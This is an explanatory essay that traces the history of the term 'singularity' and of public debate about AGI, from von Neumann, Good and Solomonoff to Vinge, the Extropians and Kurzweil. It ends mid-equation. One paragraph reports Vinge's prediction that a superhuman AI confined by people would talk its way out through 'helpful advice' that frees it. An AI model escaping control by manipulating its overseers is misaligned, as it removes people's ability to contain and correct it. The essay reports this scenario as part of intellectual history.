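# The term "Singularity" and the public discussion of artificial general intelligence

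## What singularity, narrow AI and general intelligence mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, usually judged against human ability. The terms are distinct but often appear together because many people who expect a singularity expect AGI to cause it. Neither has a universally accepted definition.

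Leaders of AI companies now use the terms "AGI" and "singularity" in public. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). For decades before that, mostly science-fiction writers, futurists and a small number of researchers used these terms. How did the idea of a singularity spread so far beyond these groups? Why did the press, over much of the same period, follow narrow systems such as chess programs? How much attention did universities, funders and professional bodies give to research on general intelligence? The answers depend on how the terms are defined, because a newspaper that printed nothing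 about a singularity in one sense may have printed plenty about it in another.

### Narrow AI and general AI

Narrow AI is a system for one task or a small family of tasks. Stockfish, a free chess program, is an example. It plays better than any human, but it can't add up a bill or explain its moves in words. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning and games, describes AI as almost always narrow. It says researchers are fond of games partly for a practical reason: a game's rules limit its scope, so it is better to study first than the full complexity of the world.

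A present-day language model, by contrast, is trained largely to predict the next word in a text, yet it can handle tasks that its makers never singled out. In an OpenAI demonstration that Axios described, GPT-6 Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. The "general" in AGI refers to this breadth.

The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow because it does arithmetic better than any person and does nothing else. The first large language models were general but barely articulate.

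Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, turned these two dimensions into a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other ranks performance, mostly against adults who have the skill in question: "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, sits in the narrow column as a Virtuoso, and Stockfish sits there as Superhuman. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, went into the general column but only at the "Emerging" level, equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. (Calculator software is on the grid too, in a row for things that aren't AI at all. The calculator illustrates the two dimensions and nothing more.)

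Two categories, narrow and general, may be too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), replaced them with five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that a system's level depends on how many tasks it has mastered and how varied they are. A graded scale seems right for in-between cases, such as a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, which is broader than Stockfish but far less general than a language model.

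Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is about how well a system must perform across its whole range of tasks to count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things, and that many people who say "AGI" now mean something superhuman. Morris and colleagues do not dispute what the early chatbots could do, but they disagree that AGI has arrived. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct has the range without the performance. They reserve "Competent AGI" for a system that reaches the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.

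### Human level, and beyond it

"Human-level AI" is the older academic phrase for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It emphasizes the level of ability, while "AGI" emphasizes the range of tasks, but many writers treat the two as synonyms. The definition is hard to apply because it doesn't specify which people or which tasks to use for the comparison.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes a definition from expert surveys, under which AGI is AI that could do the work of most occupations at least as well as an ordinary person. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher standard, defining AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, with no economic criterion. It takes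 ten broad mental abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence and weights each at 10%, so a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, an uneven profile that no single "level" describes very well.

A system could meet one of these standards and fail another. It could match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities and still fail OpenAI's test, because much valuable work needs specialist know-how. It could also pass OpenAI's test with a poor memory if it found a way to compensate.

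*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects human ability as a standard for defining AGI. People differ in schooling, culture and available tools, so "human-level" has no fixed reference point, and the paper treats it as a sociological comparison that can't serve as a definition. This is a good objection to the phrase alone, but a weaker one when the comparison group is specified. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative group of adults with at least an upper-secondary education, then reporting where each system falls among those people on ten faculties. Readers could then see whether a system beats the median person on everything, or nearly everybody on everything, though they would still have to choose which result to call "human-level".

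The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition Danaylov reproduces in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012). By this definition, Stockfish is superhuman but not superintelligent, because it only plays chess. Writers disagree about where superintelligence begins. Morris and colleagues count a general system as superintelligent once it outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. The philosopher David Chalmers sets a much higher threshold in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and keeps "superintelligence" for one that exceeds that human by at least as much as the human exceeds a mouse.

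### Three schools of thought about the singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of advanced AI, was annoyed that people lumped several ideas together under the word "singularity". In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce further advances, so people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

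*Event horizon* is the school of the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Humans have been the cleverest creatures on the planet for as long as technology has existed. The core claim is that the future will become different in kind once technology produces something cleverer. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because a person would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. Vinge compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", in a passage that Danaylov quotes.

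*Intelligence explosion* is the school of the statistician I. J. Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself, which could then do the same. Yudkowsky's core claim is more general: intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence appears.

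The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might forecast 2099 by extending today's curve of computer power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts both the event horizon claim that nobody can make such a prediction and the intelligence explosion claim that progress will outpace that curve.

The schools overlap more than the scheme suggests. Danaylov also puts Vinge in the intelligence explosion school, with some justification, since Vinge's future is unpredictable because greater-than-human minds arrive. Yudkowsky, openly irritated, also named a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", which is the vague belief that some nerds somewhere expect a huge unspecified event as part of a kind of geek religion. Yudkowsky says people pick this meaning up from a blog post about a newspaper article and learn none of the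 actual arguments.

### Chalmers's loose, core and strict senses

Chalmers instead distinguished three senses of the word, from least to most demanding. In the *loose* sense, a singularity is any situation in which ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the *core* sense, it is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism. In the *strict* sense, which is closest to the mathematical one, speed and intelligence go to infinity.

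In the strict sense, a singularity is a point at which speed or intelligence grows past every finite limit in a finite time. If computer designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves human-level AIs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so an infinite number of doublings fits inside four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the other way round. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence too passes every finite limit within the four years. Chalmers grants that physics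 presumably forbids a literal infinity, but the process might still run until it reached physical limits, and human brains are unlikely to be near those limits.

Chalmers cites Yudkowsky's schools in a footnote without pairing them off with the three senses. They pair off roughly like this:

| Chalmers's sense | What has to happen | Nearest school in Yudkowsky's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | Technological change keeps getting faster, with unpredictable consequences | Accelerating change for the speed, event horizon for the unpredictability |
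| Core | Each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, up to superintelligence | Intelligence explosion |
| Strict | Speed and intelligence go to infinity | None: even the strong claim of the intelligence explosion allows for physical limits |

The event horizon fits the loose sense worst. Both involve unpredictability, but the event horizon also requires a mind smarter than any human.

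### An AI that doubles the speed of AI research

Suppose an AI doubles the speed of a laboratory's research, so that ten years of work takes five, and nothing else changes. Is that a singularity?

An AI that doubled a laboratory's pace could easily count as a singularity in the loose sense, since change would be faster and nobody could be confident about what follows. But the loose sense has no threshold, so a much smaller speed-up could count too. The accelerating change school would see the doubling as roughly what it expected from its curve of progress. Kurzweil's own definition is stricter and requires a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. For the event horizon school, the answer depends on how intelligent the AI is. A tireless assistant of ordinary human ability might double the laboratory's pace while the staff still understood everything it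 did, in which case it would not create an event horizon.

In the core sense, the outcome depends on how much further improvement the doubling makes possible. If each improvement makes possible, on average, half of another of the same size, the first leads to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on. These add up to one extra improvement, and the process dies out. If the average is above one, each step brings more improvement than the last. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the production loop has the longest because it requires building new factories. An explosion might run on software alone, or it might stall until the chips caught up.

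The strict sense gives a plain no. A doubling is finite, and only an endless series of doublings in a limited time would do.

Something close to this example has now happened. METR, an outside evaluator with unusual access to Anthropic, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that a naive extrapolation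 puts superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. If it doesn't compound, a laboratory working twice as fast is not a singularity in Chalmers's core sense.

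## From a remark by von Neumann to Vinge's essay, 1958 to 1993

### One sentence in a memorial article

The earliest text that writers on the singularity usually quote is a sentence from Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to John von Neumann, who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early electronic computers and died in February 1957. The American Mathematical Society asked Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos and a friend of von Neumann's for 25 years, to write the tribute. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever-faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

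Ulam doesn't date the conversation or explain what drives the acceleration. He doesn't put the sentence in quotation marks, so "singularity" may have been von Neumann's word or Ulam's. He sent a first draft of the article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, and in the covering letter Ulam (1957) admitted it was "written in haste". The remark mentions technology and ways of life but not intelligent machines, although Ulam describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system elsewhere in the article. It therefore fits only the loose sense of "singularity".

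Ulam also reports that most of von Neumann's predictions about the events leading to the Second World War were right. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately, but it never came.

The article appeared in the society's *Bulletin*, whose readers were mathematicians and would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam gives no hint that he meant the term in this sense. Later writers mostly meant a simpler kind of singularity, in which a quantity grows to infinity.

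### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or equation stops giving a usable answer. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. A growing quantity has one if it grows past every finite number before some fixed time.

Exponential growth never does this. If a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size, then dx/dt = x, and starting from 1 the solution is x = eᵗ. It doubles every 0.69 units of time, forever. At t = 100 it is still finite, though it has 44 digits.

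Now let the rate equal the square of the size, so that dx/dt = x². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives −1/x = t − 1, again starting from 1, and therefore

x = 1/(1 − t).

The quantity is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. At t = 1 it has no value. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit.

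The exponent doesn't have to be 2 to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that the quantity becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 (n = 1) gives a singularity at t = 1, and an exponent of 1.1 (n = 10) gives one at t = 10. Any exponent above 1 eventually gives a singularity, while an exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. This makes forecasting difficult, because real data are noisy and it can be very hard to tell 1 from 1.1.

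### The Doomsday formula

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an equation of this kind for the human population in the journal *Science*. They called the article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors supposed that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate against nature, so that a larger population grows faster per head. They fitted the idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

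N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the growth law behind it, which is very nearly dN/dt proportional to N². The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%, and the authors put an uncertainty of five and a half years on the date. They joked that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years.

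For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99 this is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion. The same calculation for later years gives:

| Year | Years left until 2026.87 | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.79 billion | about 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.88 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 1.87 | 96.3 billion | about 8.2 billion |

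The formula did well for many years. Stuart Umpleby, who followed its record, wrote to *Science* in 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to his own list of papers. Willms found the population still ahead in 1994. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break with the curve around 2000. By then the formula required the population to grow by 3.7% a year, while the actual rate was about 1.3%. By 2025 it required 53%, and the actual rate was less than 1%. The formula's date, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed, with roughly 8.3 billion people alive.

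The paper reached far more people than Ulam's tribute. Time magazine described von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race", and Walt Kelly drew three cartoons about the paper.

Von Foerster and his colleagues used the word "singularity" for their date, but only in the mathematical sense. Their paper, which belongs to a separate line of work, was about birth control and crowding and didn't discuss thinking machines. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity doesn't include the Doomsday paper among its thirty sources. Later writers connected the two, as in an essay read on the SSC Podcast (2019). The connection is natural enough if more people produce more technology and more technology supports more people. Falling birth rates would then break the loop, and machines that could do the inventing might restart it.

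### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had been a wartime codebreaker with Alan Turing, described machines that would do the inventing themselves. He sketched the idea in a lecture at IBM in 1959. According to a note by Good quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the full version came from two talks, one at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and one to electrical engineers in January 1963. The full version was published in 1965 in *Advances in Computers*, a series of technical surveys.

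The argument goes like this:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than people at designing machines, and could design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design a machine better than itself.
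5. That machine could design a better one again, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good left the fourth step unstated, and Chalmers supplied it in his reconstruction. The third step follows from the definition. The argument could fail at the fifth step, although Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, because the first four steps don't determine the size of each improvement. If every machine were better than its maker by a smaller margin than the one before, the series could continue forever and still level off. Chalmers adds the conditions that intelligence can be compared between systems and that each machine does what it is capable of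 doing.

Another gap in Good's argument is that he compared his machine with "any man however clever", but large numbers of engineers design computers together, using tools that took generations to develop. A machine could beat every one of those engineers individually and still be worse at designing computers than the whole profession. Enough copies of the machine would close this gap, but then the argument depends on how many copies people can afford, which isn't part of Good's definition.

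Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, and this counts against his sense of timing but doesn't affect his argument, which only concerns what would happen once the machine existed.

Good also had a stronger reason for wanting the machine than most later quotations suggest. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes his article's opening claim that human survival depends on building it early. Later quotations also often omit his proviso that the machine be docile. Chalmers, for example, quotes the famous passage but stops just before the proviso.

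The article drew little academic response. Chalmers, who calls Good an eminent academic, says it was "largely unappreciated at the time" and that most of the later discussion took place outside universities. Part of the reason may be that the article's most consequential claim came with a good deal of speculative neuroscience. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) has two sentences about the machine and its successors and four about the brain, mainly about a "subassembly theory" of how neurons store memories and meanings. Good thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought.

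### Solomonoff's equations and the halving series

Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who studied how machines could learn by induction, gave numerical estimates for a similar process. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) treats matching one designer and matching a whole profession as separate milestones. A machine would first reach roughly the problem-solving ability of one person in a few fields. Perhaps ten years later, ten thousand copies would match the computer science community. A machine with many times that community's capacity would come later still.

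His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, with the human community as 1. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, money and cheap computing add researchers. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173 so that the human community alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years, as he thought it was doing in 1985. With twice as many researchers, the doubling would take two years.

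Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² makes the community grow to infinity in a finite time, as the x² did above. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting prices, this takes about 11 years. It takes about four and a half years with ten times the money, and a little over 21 with a tenth of the money. The highest of these spending levels is a hundred times the lowest but brings the date forward by only about 17 years, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

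Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. At the rate of improvement he assumed, their price would drop to $100 million by around 2025. The software was much harder to date because it depended on a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take between one and fifty years to develop.

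He didn't believe in the infinity. When one appears in science, he wrote, it usually means that the equations no longer hold. He worried most about the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling exponentially. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. To convey what this would mean, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and digital computers all arriving in a single year.

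The article appeared in *Human Systems Management*, a management journal, which was a strange place to look for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring at the Singularity", which Chalmers quotes, gives a much simpler version in which AI designers keep doubling the speed of their own computers. In this halving series, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so endless doublings fit into four years.

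Solomonoff's argument depends on the number of researchers and on falling prices, whereas this series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as much thinking as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the total is eight years. If each takes twice as much thinking as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and there is no singularity.

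The series also assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. If a factory needs six months to make each new generation of chips, however fast the designers think, the doublings take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on. Because every doubling takes more than six months, speed never becomes infinite, though it still grows exponentially, and very quickly by ordinary standards.

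In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, x, the equation for speed becomes dx/dt = x². Having computers do the research instead of people is enough to produce the singularity in the equations, though the chip factory objection applies to this model too.

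Yudkowsky predicted in an essay that a singularity would occur by 2021. Chalmers notes that by 2010 Yudkowsky had marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed the date or the argument from hardware trends.

### Vinge's word for it

Good wrote of an explosion and Solomonoff of an infinity point, but neither called the event "the singularity". Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, used that name. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he says he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He recalls realizing there that if people ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be different, and in some sense unknowable, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

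Vinge wrote this up in about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website, he calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Much of it is a complaint that the singularity made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible, which he said already troubled a number of science-fiction authors. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

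Vinge made the full argument ten years later, in a talk at NASA's Vision-21 symposium, where he predicted that the human era would end shortly after the next thirty years. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the symposium was held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993 for people interested in "speculative far-term concepts". One contributor proposed an organisation to survey and eventually colonise the Milky Way. The abstract of NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) describes the meeting's subject as the technology that space exploration would need over the next thousand years.

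Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave four routes to an intelligence greater than human:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as one superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
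- Biologists could improve the human intellect directly.

Only the first route is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge thought the routes that amplify human intelligence were probably easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and thought the internet might lead to the singularity first.

The first three routes depend heavily on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computers. He was responding to a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the last thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, and 2030 is a little over three years away.

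Vinge also described how his forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude too weak. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, there might never be a singularity. Hardware progress would instead level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complicated design work. People would have some very powerful computers, but none would ever become conscious.

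Vinge argues first that the future beyond the Singularity is unpredictable because progress would be so fast. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can imagine the consequences of an action without living through them, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would speed up progress in the same way, and that progress would include the creation of still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals.

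Speed alone wouldn't make such a mind incomprehensible, though. Vinge calls a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and he thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only such minds. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. If it wouldn't, people may be similarly unable to understand a strongly superhuman mind, however hard they think about it.

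Vinge also expected the idea of a self to no longer apply, because minds that can copy themselves, merge and share thoughts directly would have no fixed boundaries. Human ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that communicate only through narrow channels such as speech. In a 1995 *Wired* interview excerpted by Elon University, Vinge said he chose the word "Singularity" because things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point.

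Vinge did not keep strictly to his claim that nobody can see past the singularity. He predicts, among other things, that competition between countries and companies will defeat any ban and that a superhuman AI will talk its way out of confinement. He argues that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Most of his predictions concern the approach to the singularity or its first moments, so they don't flatly contradict his claim. But he also names human extinction as a possible outcome, which implies some knowledge of what comes afterward.

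Vinge thought von Neumann was still talking about normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but faulted him for not following it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

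A slightly changed version of the essay ran in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine for general readers. Vinge put a notice at the top of the text letting anyone copy, translate and distribute the whole article in any medium, as long as they kept the notice.

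## How books, online groups and conferences made the idea public, 1993 to 2009

### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity had a small following online years before most people had heard the word. The Extropians, a loose movement strongest in California, hoped technology would let people live indefinitely and escape other biological limits. They did much of their arguing on email lists. One of them, who went by Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. That was two years before Vinge's talk for NASA, so the Extropians presumably got the idea from his earlier fiction and journalism.

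"Singularitarian" later came to mean an activist who works to bring about a singularity, and Yudkowsky contributed a lot to this change. In November 1996, aged 17, he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity", an essay about computer designers who keep doubling their own speed. A Singularitarian mailing list opened in March 1999, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity", which he posted to three lists, and "The Singularitarian Principles", which describes the Singularity as a secular, non-mystical event.

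On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which added the condition of friendliness to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. At first Yudkowsky had mainly wanted to hasten the singularity, but within about eight months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be benevolent, and he turned to how to make it so.

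The Institute was tiny. It began work on its own programming language for AI in 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he still needed an executive director and some bright programmers.

### Joy's warning and the Stanford symposium

A few months before the Institute was founded, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much larger audience. In a long feature in Wired's April 2000 issue, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) could make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to the day in autumn 1998 when he ran into Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference where both had spoken.

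Joy contrasted these technologies with nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large plants that governments can watch. An engineered virus or a self-copying machine mostly needs knowledge, so a small group could build one, and once released it could multiply by itself. He concluded that people should give up some lines of research, a policy he called relinquishment. Karin (2000), who ran an American supercomputing partnership, noted that the article was getting "a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy about it.

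In 1999, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec both published books arguing that machines would overtake people in the coming century. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wanted researchers to discuss such forecasts in public. He organised a symposium at Indiana University that year and a bigger, free one at Stanford on 1 April 2000, titled "Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?" Zero Powers advertised the Stanford event on the Extropians' list in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?* (2000), and Slashdot announced it to programmers in *Spiritual Robots Symposium* (2000). A notice on the Doug Engelbart Institute's website said to expect heavy press attendance because of Joy's article.

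Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, were the main speakers. "The question was serious", Kevin Kelly of Wired, another participant, recalled in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* The panel had a gap, though: Hofstadter invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. The speakers could disagree about dates and dangers, but the most basic objection had no advocate on the stage. Even so, Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called it the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. (The Foresight Institute promotes nanotechnology and had one of its own people on the panel.)

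Moravec answered Joy directly in the talk transcribed in organism.earth's *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. He put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero", since any company that used them to improve a process slightly would grow at its competitors' expense. He expected defences to develop as they do in an immune system. If someone made a new disease, perhaps a thousand times as many people would work against it. This only partly answers Joy, because an immune system adapts after an infection, and Joy was worried about harms that might leave nobody to adapt.

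Moravec thought a computer of the year 2000 had about the capacity of a guppy. He expected household robots to reach the level of a lizard, perhaps by 2010, and that of a mouse about ten years later. Later generations would rehearse their actions in a simulated world and then reason abstractly. He expected the whole development to take thirty or forty years, which he said was roughly the time scale all the speakers had in mind.

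### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil had made his name with a reading machine for the blind and worked on speech recognition. By the time of the symposium he was the best-known forecaster of machine intelligence. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a press profile, credited his 1999 bestseller *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with reviving a "long-languishing debate" and predicted his next book within a year, but the book took four years. In the meantime he published its central argument as an essay, which begins by promising readers $40 trillion. Molloy (2001), a subscriber to the Extropians' list, copied out the whole essay in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* in case it vanished from the internet.

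In the essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues as follows:

1. An evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to make the next, so it speeds up exponentially.
2. As the process becomes more effective, it attracts more resources. The rate of exponential growth therefore grows too.
3. Technology is an evolutionary process, a continuation of the biological one.
4. Any single method follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. When one method flattens out, another replaces it, and the overall growth continues.

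Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much speed $1,000 bought in each. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits, so Kurzweil expected the trend to continue after the end of Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors. He thought Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, possibly made of carbon nanotubes, would take over.

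The chart is evidence for the fourth step, but it covers only computing and only the past. Solomonoff had looked at the same succession of technologies in 1985 and called the belief that more would follow a matter of faith. The physicist Paul Davies made a similar objection in his *Nature* review of Kurzweil's later book, saying that exponential growth never lasts.

Kurzweil also gave the law a mathematical form. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that computers add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to V. Then

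dV/dt = kV,

which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the equation becomes

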